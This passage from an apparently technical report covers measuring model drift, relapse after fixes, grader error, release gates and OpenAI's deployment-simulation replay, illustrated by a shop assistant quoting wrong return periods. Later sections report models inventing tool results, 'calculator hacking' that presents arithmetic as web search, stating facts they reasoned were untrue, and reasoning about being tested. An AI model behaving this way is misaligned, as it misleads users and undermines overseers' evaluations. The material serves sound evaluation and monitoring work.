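In May 2026, the eight runs gave values from 0.74 to 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and all eight runs gave exactly zero. Liu thinks a silent model update is the only plausible explanation.

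Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the eight June runs shared the same code, account and route to the model, so one fault could have affected them all. Their agreement shows that something differed in June, but not what it was.

One possible cause is the proxy, api2d, through which Liu reached GPT-4o. It could have changed the model or its settings without any action by OpenAI. This does happen elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 failed the identity check, including one sold as GPT-4o-mini that resembled a small Qwen model. Their audit does not establish what api2d did in June, but it shows that a dated model name in a request to a proxy is poor evidence of which model answered.

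A software fault is another possibility, and the exact zeros suggest one. The agent picks its approaches at random, so separate training runs should end with slightly different weights even if the judge has no preferences. Identical weights in every run would make sense if the weights never changed, for example because the judge's replies were empty or the software could not read them. In another part of the study, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result with zero accuracy and no preferences as a data artefact.

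On 27 June, Liu tried the same dated name through another service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned, with averages of 1.25 and 1.01 in two sets of five runs. If OpenAI had updated the model, either it had reversed the update by then or the update never reached this route. Liu calls a test through DMXAPI an official-API replication in one passage but writes in another that nobody attempted one. The evidence supports a change somewhere between Liu's code and the model, but does not show that OpenAI made it. The judge's raw replies from June would show whether the software had failed, and a few requests sent directly to OpenAI on the same day could have tested the proxy.

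### Whom each remedy requires one to trust

The available remedies depend on different people behaving honestly and competently:

| Remedy | What the customer gets | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Change notices | A date and description for each announced change | The provider, to notice and announce every important change |
| Pinned version | A dated name that should keep leading to the same model | The provider, to keep the system behind the name fixed |
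| Attestation | Signed evidence of the configuration that produced a reply | The hardware maker, and the provider to set up the system honestly |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Statistical evidence that the output has changed | Whoever made the baseline, and the provider not to give the test prompts special treatment |

Change notices take little effort and can explain what changed, which no outside test can do reliably. But they can't cover changes the provider hasn't noticed. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before Anthropic found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

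Pinning a model version protects a customer from planned upgrades, so it is worth doing even though the customer cannot verify it. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can also check a hash of the weights and keep the serving software fixed. It then has to trust only its own engineers and suppliers.

#### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation gives a customer of a hosted service something closer to that hash. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. At start-up, the system commits to particular weights and settings, and the hardware ties a signing key to that configuration. The system signs each reply with the key, so the customer can check which configuration produced it without seeing the weights.

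This would catch a provider that had trained a new model to give the old answers to known test prompts, because the signature depends on the configuration rather than the answers. It would not stop a provider that controlled the whole attestation process. It also covers only what runs inside the protected environment, so a filter outside it could still change unnoticed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that commercial use would need suitable hardware and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services. A harmless software patch would also change the attested configuration, so customers would need to know which differences matter.

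Cryptographic proofs could reduce the reliance on hardware, but in one system that Chauvin and colleagues cite in their work on log-probabilities, a proof took several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

#### Tests the shop can run now

Behavioural fingerprinting doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but a provider that recognises the test prompts could answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the test, and keeping the rest secret and changing them over time. If answers to the secret prompts show a change but answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the test.

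The shop could pin its model and send two small sets of test prompts every day. One would go straight to the provider, through the same account and route as customers' questions. The other would go through the whole assistant, including its instructions, policy search and a fixed set of invented memories. If only the replies to the second set change, the cause is probably in the shop's own software or documents, although a provider's filter might also react to the added text. If the replies to both sets change on 12 October, the shop should suspect the provider or the route and compare errors about the return period before and after that date. The shop should keep the raw test replies with its generation records, because it cannot go back in October to collect a baseline for September.

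## Measuring drift and relapse rates

If the shop's daily test replies change on 12 October, the shop knows that something in the system is different, but not whether the assistant now gives wrong return periods more often. To find out, it has to count failures before and after that date. These counts can mislead because an unchanged system also gives different answers from run to run, and because the grader (the model or rule that labels replies as failures) makes mistakes.

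### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of real outputs that show a behaviour | Wrong return periods per 100,000 replies to customers |
| Drift rate | Share of fixed test inputs on which two versions give different outcomes | Test conversations that pass under one model version and fail under the other |
| Relapse rate | Share of previously fixed failures that fail again | Repaired conversations in which the 60-day answer returns |
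| Time to relapse | Turns, days or releases between a fix and the next failure | Days until a repaired conversation fails again |

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, write the drift rate between versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome under version *t*. Their outcomes are types of action, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. A switch from "30 days" to "60 days" would therefore count as no change, since both are answers, and they recommend scoring correctness separately. The shop could instead define its outcomes as "right period", "wrong period" and "no period". Even then, the drift rate has no direction. An update that corrects ten errors and one that introduces ten have the same *D*.

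The relapse rate depends on what counts as fixed. In the earlier ablation, deleting the memory entry still left a 5% chance of "60 days". A conversation with that failure rate has a 36% chance of passing 20 reruns in a row (0.95²⁰), so 20 passes are weak evidence of a fix. If a case passes all of *n* runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). The shop would need about 60 clean runs to show that the rate is below 5%. Some cases also enter the collection after a single unlucky reply, and most of their reruns would pass even without a fix.

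### The null rate

Before interpreting a drift rate, an analyst needs the null rate, which is how often two runs of the same version disagree. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,506 multiple-choice opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. Two runs of the March version disagreed 2.8% of the time, and two runs of the June version 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%. If the null rates had been 25%, randomness could have explained nearly all of it.

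The null rate also depends on how the analyst compares replies. Nicholson counted every rewording as a new answer and found that, even at temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. Chen and colleagues instead extracted the answer from each reply and compared only those.

This calculation shows why both versions need a null rate. Suppose a test conversation fails with probability *p* under the old version and *q* under the new one. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of the new version disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run of each disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two null rates from the drift rate leaves (*p* − *q*)². If *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%, the null rates are 18% and 42%, and the drift rate is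 34%. The failure rate triples, but the drift rate exceeds the average null rate by only 4 percentage points.

The drift rate is therefore good for finding inputs whose outcome has reversed, such as a conversation that used to pass every time and now fails every time. To detect a small rise in failures across many inputs, the shop should compare the failure rates directly, because the drift rate is poor at revealing such a change.

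### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the shop has a regression set of 200 conversations whose faults it has fixed. After a model update, 14 conversations fail, a relapse rate of 7%. The shop reruns the old version on the same day and 5 fail, or 2.5%, which suggests the update added about 4.5 percentage points rather than 7.

Whether chance could explain the difference depends on how many conversations failed under both versions. If the versions were equally reliable, a conversation that failed under only one of them would be as likely to have failed under the old version as under the new one, like a coin toss. The test therefore uses only these conversations:

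| Failed under both versions | Failed only under the new version | Failed only under the old version | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

The same totals can be weak or strong evidence, so the shop needs to keep each case's result as well as the totals.

For larger numbers, analysts often use McNemar's test. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 conversations, 30 change from pass to fail after an update and 12 change from fail to pass. The statistic is

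(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7.

The drift rate is 4.2%, and the failure rate has risen by 1.8 points. Chance alone would produce a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 7.7 about 0.5% of the time, so the update has probably made the assistant worse. If 21 conversations had changed in each direction, the drift rate would be the same but the statistic would be zero.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on medical exam questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. They concluded that the June versions had corrected old errors and made new ones. This is probably right, but rerunning the March version would also have changed some answers, and the null rates from the opinion survey do not show how many.

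### How small a change a test can detect

A test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) presents a test and reports the smallest difference it can detect. The test measures tendencies such as self-interest, meaning whether a model accepts more resources or influence than its task needs. The self-interest test has 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and another model grades the answers. Kaplan applied it to many altered versions of two small open models.

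Kaplan first ran each of the 40 versions twice, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a difference in two of the 40 cases, as expected from a 5% error rate. Kaplan then calculated the minimum detectable drift, which is the smallest change the test would find 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. It was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models.

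Halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Extra paraphrases help less, since a model that fails one phrasing of a question tends to fail the others. The grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so using a more consistent one would barely reduce the minimum detectable drift. Rare behaviours need far more data. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model version.

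To check that the test could find a real change, Kaplan trained the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, one model's self-interest score was only 1.2 points lower than that of a copy trained on correct advice, a difference too small to detect. But this model normally reasons before answering, and with reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A "no change" result therefore applies only to the settings tested, and the shop should repeat its own test if it shortens the assistant's reasoning to save money.

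An average over many behaviours can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, harmful training had no detectable effect on the overall score, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. In the main study, for which Kaplan wrote new questions, it fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select a category for its large effect, so the shop should also confirm a surprising result on new cases.

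Kaplan's precautions are useful for comparing any two versions of a model, but the experiments did not include a provider's update. In those experiments, the same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and a company that buys access to a model cannot choose the server. The shop can at least alternate requests between the two versions, so that neither gets all its replies at a busy hour.

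### Relapse within a conversation

The word "relapse" covers failures on three timescales. A model may start following a withdrawn instruction again later in the same conversation, repeat an error in a new session after a user corrected it, or fail again after a new release. These have different causes, so a single relapse rate for all three would be hard to interpret.

*Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studied the first kind in programming tasks. In each scripted dialogue, the user asked for two, five or eight extra functions with particular names, then withdrew one of the requests. A model relapsed if its final code still contained the unwanted function. When other turns separated the request from its withdrawal, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two requests, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models never relapsed, in 600 and 594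 cases respectively. In the Qwen model, the problem appeared as soon as the user withdrew the request and did not detectably grow over later turns.

The scripts contained only the user's messages, and the model answered once, at the end. It had not written the unwanted function earlier in the conversation, so the experiment tests whether a model takes account of a withdrawal more than whether it returns to earlier behaviour.

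Zhu's remedy is a ledger in which software records every requirement and marks those the user withdraws. Before the model answers, the software combines the requirements still in force into one new prompt. With this ledger, the small model relapsed in 0 of 2,968 cases, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.1%. A drawback of the ledger was that 6.7% to 10.6% of the answers contained code that the checker could not read, and Zhu left these out of the relapse rate. In one comparison, the model relapsed in 13.5% of cases without the ledger, and 6.0% of its answers with the ledger were unreadable, so the relapse rate would still have been lower with the ledger if every unreadable answer had been a relapse.

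In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) found the same problem with everyday formatting rules, such as a word limit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still followed withdrawn rules on 11% of the turns after a change. They counted only rules that an ordinary reply would satisfy by chance at most 10% of the time, because a reply might, for instance, lack commas by coincidence rather than because of an earlier ban.

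After being trained to write out the current rules before answering, the model listed them correctly on 92% of turns in familiar kinds of dialogue, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. A correct list of instructions in a log is therefore poor evidence that the model obeyed them. Further training that used relapses as examples of bad answers brought the relapse rate below its original level.

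The two studies had conflicting results on whether mentioning a withdrawn rule helps. In Zhu's experiment, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced relapses from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length had no detectable effect. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a ledger that named the withdrawn rules under a heading telling it not to follow them, relapses rose from 13.0% to 38.0%. With only the current rules in the ledger, the relapse rate was 14.8%, about the same as with no ledger. The studies used different tasks and models, so the question remains open, but these results make leaving out the old rule the safer choice. The shop should replace "60 days" with "30 days" in the memory entry, rather than add a note that the 60-day period no longer applies.

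### Relapse in new sessions and after new releases

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested whether a correction carries over to a new session. In December 2025 they asked six AI systems to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking a partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 54 of 1,600 requests and ChatGPT 5.2 with 142. When the researchers replied that the message was harmful, the systems agreed every time. The researchers then sent the same requests in new sessions:

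| System | Complied again the same day | Complied again after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 54 of 54 (100%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 137 of 142 (96.5%) | 140 of 142 (98.6%) |

This is expected, because a correction changes only the context of that conversation, not the weights. It is more accurate to say that nobody had fixed the fault than that it came back. Likewise, if a customer gets the shop's assistant to admit a mistake, the shop should not record the case as fixed until someone has changed the memory entry, the instructions or the model.

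The shop also needs to know how long its fixes last across new releases. Suppose 14 of the 200 repaired conversations fail at the first release after the fix, leaving 186. The shop then removes 46 of these because they concern products it no longer sells. At the second release, 7 of the remaining 140 fail. The share still free of relapse is (186/200) × (133/140) = 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88%. Counting 21 failures out of 200 would give a relapse-free share of 89.5%, which is too high because it treats the removed cases, which statisticians call censored, as if they had passed the second test.

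The time to the first failure also depends on how often the shop tests. If every case has a 2.5% chance of failing on any run, about 40% of them will fail at least once in 20 daily runs of an unchanged system. The shop should therefore rerun a failed case several times before recording a relapse, and run it the same number of times on the old version.

### Counting failures in real conversations

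A regression set consists largely of past failures, so its failure rate does not show how many customers receive a wrong answer. The shop needs to measure the prevalence of wrong answers in real conversations. If it examines 300,000 turns and finds no wrong return period, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/300,000, or 1 per 100,000.

This limit assumes that the turns are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80%, the limit rises to 1.25 per 100,000. Turns from the same conversation provide less evidence than the same number from different customers. Zhu's sample is small enough that its result of 0 in 2,968 is compatible with a rate of 100 per 100,000, which would be a serious problem in a busy shop.

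#### Errors by the grader

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe how grader errors affect a measured rate:

observed rate = *F* + (*T* − *F*) × true rate,

where *T* is the share of real failures that the grader flags and *F* is the share of correct replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose 20 replies in 100,000 really contain a wrong return period. The grader catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of correct replies. It then reports about 120 failures, of which 100 are false. If the shop eliminated the error completely, the count would fall only to 100.

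Subtracting the expected false flags works when failures are common, but is impractical here. To estimate *F* with a standard error of 2 per 100,000, people would have to label about 2.5 million correct replies. It is much easier to read the 120 flagged replies and count the real failures. People would still miss any failure that the grader did not flag, so they should also read some unflagged replies, especially those whose context contained two different return periods.

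Grading the old and new versions in the same way removes only part of the effect of a grader's errors, although Kaplan argues that they cancel out. In the formula, the false flags cancel, but the measured change is still *T* − *F* times the real one. Kaplan's grader for medical advice flagged 77% of the answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones, so it would measure a real rise of 10 points as 7.7.

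A grader's errors may also change when the model's style does. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's code directly to an automatic checker, and the share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started adding formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June code passed. The code had improved, although any application that used the raw output would have broken. Similarly, a grader that searches for "60 days" would wrongly flag a new model's answer that reads, "The period used to be 60 days, but it is now 30."

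#### Changes in who is asking

An error's prevalence can change even when the system does not. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong return period in 50 of every 100,000 replies to returning customers, many of whom have old memory entries, and in 5 of every 100,000 replies to new customers. If a third of the replies go to returning customers, the overall rate is 20 per 100,000. In December, new customers shopping for Christmas reduce that share to a tenth, and the overall rate falls to 9.5. The error appears to have halved, but the rate within each group is unchanged.

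To correct for this, the shop can calculate each group's December rate and weight it by the group's September share, which again gives 20 overall. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users, prompts, retrieved documents and models as possible causes of drift, and suggests tracking error rates for subgroups. The log must record each customer's group, although this adds to the personal information it holds.

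Measured drift also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. The June version called almost every number composite, and half of the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored nearly 100% on a test set of only composite numbers.

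### Checking every day

An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if the analyst checks the data once. An analyst who ran an independent test every day for 30 days would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). *Anytime-valid* tests control the error rate however often the analyst checks.

One such test keeps a running score, called an e-process. Suppose the assistant has failed in at most 2% of test conversations until now, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 10%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. As long as the failure rate stays at 2% or below, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Three failures in the first 20 conversations would bring it to about 29, so the shop could raise an alarm without waiting for the end of the month.

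*Who Drifted* (2026) tested an e-process on graders, which can also drift, for example when a provider updates the model that does the grading. The method has the grader score a stream of anchor items to distinguish changes in the grader from changes in the system. On two datasets, a rolling *z*-test, which repeatedly applies an ordinary significance test to recent results, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams without drift. A second conventional method controlled false alarms but missed a subtle shift towards leniency and needed extra calibration data. The e-process kept false alarms within its limit and detected all the changes, given enough anchor items.

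The shop could check its grader against 200 old replies whose labels its staff have agreed on. If the grader starts to label these differently, it has changed. When the shop adopts a new grader, it should use it to regrade the stored replies from earlier months. Otherwise the graph of failures may jump on the day of the switch, and someone may blame the assistant.

### Regression sets and release gates

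A release gate blocks an update until it passes specified tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the company using a model write down the behaviour it requires, group its test cases by risk and set a threshold for each group. The paper's example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. If the new version misses any threshold, the company reviews the update before adopting it.

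They tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code remained stable across versions, but tasks requiring a strict data format often broke, which a single average could have hidden. They saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suggest that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Because they ran each prompt so few times and had no null rate, ordinary randomness is at least as good an explanation.

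Chishti and colleagues say they set their thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how to choose them for a system whose answers vary. A rule of "no failures" can be too lenient when the test is small. A version that violates a security rule in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without a violation. The rule can also be too strict to use. If the shop's old version randomly fails each of its 200 regression cases 2.5% of the time, the rule would block that version more than 99% of the time, even with no changes.

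A better rule limits how much worse the new version may be. In the shop's example with two shared failures, the estimated increase is 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 8.2. If the shop will accept an increase of at most 2 points, the gate passes an update only when the upper end of the interval is below 2, so it blocks this one. With 200 cases, it would probably also block a new version that was as good as the old one. If 5% of cases differ between runs, the shop needs at least 480 cases to reduce the margin of error to 2 points.

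Requiring an upper limit means that an update passes only if the evidence shows it is acceptable, whereas a gate that blocks only significant increases would pass almost any update if the test were small enough. Feng and colleagues apply the same principle to graded replies. They treat the failure rate as too high until the evidence shows otherwise, and they allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the shop will accept a failure rate of up to 5%. People check the grader on 50 known failures, of which it flags 45, and on 150 correct replies, of which it wrongly flags 3. The grader then assesses 10,000 new replies. If exactly 5% of them were failures, it would be expected to flag 6.4%, but to pass with 95% confidence it must flag no more than about 4.5%. Most of this safety margin comes from having checked only 150 correct replies, so the shop would gain more by labelling more correct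 replies than by grading another 10,000 new ones.

#### When the test cases leak

A regression set becomes less informative if a model learns its answers. The provider might train on the shop's requests, or the shop might fine-tune its own model on the same conversations. Engineers can cause a similar problem without training, by rewriting the instructions until every known case passes. The assistant may then handle the boots conversation correctly and still give another customer the wrong period for a coat.

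Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set. The permanent set allows comparisons over time, and the fresh set can show that a fix works only on familiar cases. If 1% of the old cases fail but 6% of new conversations with the same kind of conflict fail, the shop should suspect leakage or a fix that is too narrow. It could collect the fresh cases from recent logs, keep them out of training data and let engineers see them only after the gate decision.

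A gate works only for updates the shop can refuse. If the provider changes the system behind an existing model name, customers may receive the new answers before the next test runs. The shop can then switch to another model that has already passed the test or, until it finds the cause, have the assistant link to the returns policy instead of stating a return period.

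## Testing a new model by replaying logged conversations

Besides rerunning its regression set before a release, a company can have the new model write the next reply in a random sample of logged conversations. This gives an estimate of how often the model will fail in ordinary use and can reveal mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI published a method for doing this, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tested it with conversations from four successive ChatGPT models.

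### The five steps

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. What remains is the prefix.
2. Give each prefix to the candidate model, in a set-up as close as possible to the real service, and record its reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
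4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader for each one, and measure the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast of the behaviour's prevalence after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The shop could do the same with the contexts it saved in September, including the memory entries. If a candidate model gives a wrong return period in 30 of 100,000 replies, the shop would forecast the same error rate after release.

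Each replay stops after one reply because the customer's next message would depend on the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The prefix still contains the old model's replies, so if the old model has already promised 60 days, the new model may repeat the promise even if it would not have made it itself.

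### Whose conversations OpenAI used

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Software removed account links and identifying details beforehand.

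The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments. The shop's assistant would use the API, so the published rates do not describe assistants like it. The rates may also not apply to people who opt out, because they may discuss more sensitive subjects.

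GPT-5 Thinking graded each model's replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to have finished a task, and stating in the reasoning that the conversation is a test.

### How good the forecasts were

Before releasing a model, a company wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three model changes, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

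The gap is partly due to how the researchers counted ties. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the difficult prompts, and the researchers counted "no difference" as wrong. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Nine of the 13 large changes came from earlier releases, for which the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect.

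Replay also predicts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast that assumed no change would probably also achieve a high correlation, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare.

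#### No overall gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues tested that assumption directly for GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.2's real rates as the alternative forecast. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
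| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the forecasts, the researchers used a penalty that grows as the real count becomes less likely under the forecast. If the forecast probability is *p* and a grader flags *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is

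−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

For calculator hacking, this penalty is about 388 per 100,000 replies for the replay forecast and 332 for the assumption of no change, so replay did worse by about 56. It did worse by 100 on untrue facts and better by 97 on tool results. Over all 20 behaviours, replay's total penalty was about 65 higher. Replay did better on 11 behaviours and worse on nine, and the one-sided *p*-value was 0.66, so the test provides no evidence that replay was more accurate overall. But three behaviours account for most of the differences, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

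Replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most to a company, but it learns which rates have changed only after release. Counting only large changes also favours replay, because the no-change forecast is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is therefore better used to warn of a possible large change than to replace the last known rate.

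Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. They revised it on 20 April, after the release, when they had improved their software but had not yet looked at the real rates. Once they had looked, they found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this error raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected the forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. Replay still beat these for six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat the result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

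#### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4. Instead it rose to 35.2, about three times the earlier rate and 21 times the forecast.

The same behaviour is the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later used that model to replay conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. An audit can reveal that a behaviour exists even when the replay gives a wrong estimate of how common it will be.

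For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 2.9 of 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit would detect every kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. One relatively common behaviour, found in retrospect, is weak evidence for that assumption.

### Where the errors came from

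A forecast can fail because people have different conversations after the release, or because the test environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. For each behaviour, this gives two ratios:

- conversation shift = GPT-5.4's replay rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / its replay rate on its own conversations
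- environment error = GPT-5.4's replay rate on its own conversations / its real rate

Multiplying the two errors gives the forecast divided by the real rate. Suppose the shop forecasts 10 wrong return periods per 100,000 replies, replaying the new model's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 40. Both ratios are 0.5, so the forecast is a quarter of the real rate. If the real rate had been 10, the environment error would have been 2, and the forecast would have been correct only because the two errors cancelled out.

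The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this, but the study includes no ChatGPT forecast made after the fix.

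#### Changes while the same model is in service

The researchers also compared weekly rates and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed between successive models. The largest changes, however, were bigger between models than within one model's time in service. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to its system prompts during these periods rather than from users.

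A company that compares failures in the weeks before and after a release can mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this problem. If the replay is meant to forecast the real failure rate, the conversations should also be recent, because the mix of users changes over time. OpenAI's sample from GPT-5.2 ended on 31 January, while the measurements of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March.

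### Why models rarely recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To see how easily a model can recognise replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label each conversation as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests.

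The difference comes from the prompts, because everything before the new reply in a replay comes from a real conversation. The labelling model's reasoning mentioned obvious features of conventional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations it mislabelled as tests often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

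The researchers also looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. This occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in up to 76% of conventional tests. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the rate was slightly higher in real conversations because unexpected events, such as tool errors, prompt models to reason that they may be in a test.

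### Replaying agents

Agents are harder to replay because they need results from tools, and the systems behind those tools may have changed since the original run, as with the courier booking. An untested model with access to the live systems could also cause the harm the company is trying to predict.

OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools. Without further information this simulator would have to guess, so Williams and colleagues gave it:

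- the original run, so that it can return the same result when the new model makes the same call, and reproduce temporary faults;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands;
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

The test of the simulator used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real ending of a task and the replayed one in random order and had to pick the real one. With the basic simulator, the judge wrongly chose the replay 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

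This score is a limited measure of realism. The researchers tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and used only tasks whose complete code they had. The original run is also less useful when the new model takes different steps. Comparing simulated failure rates with known ones is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

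Replay can also test whether a fix works. OpenAI added new safeguards and reran a small set of internal tasks in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the ones they missed were low-severity.

#### A later test with GPT-6 Astra

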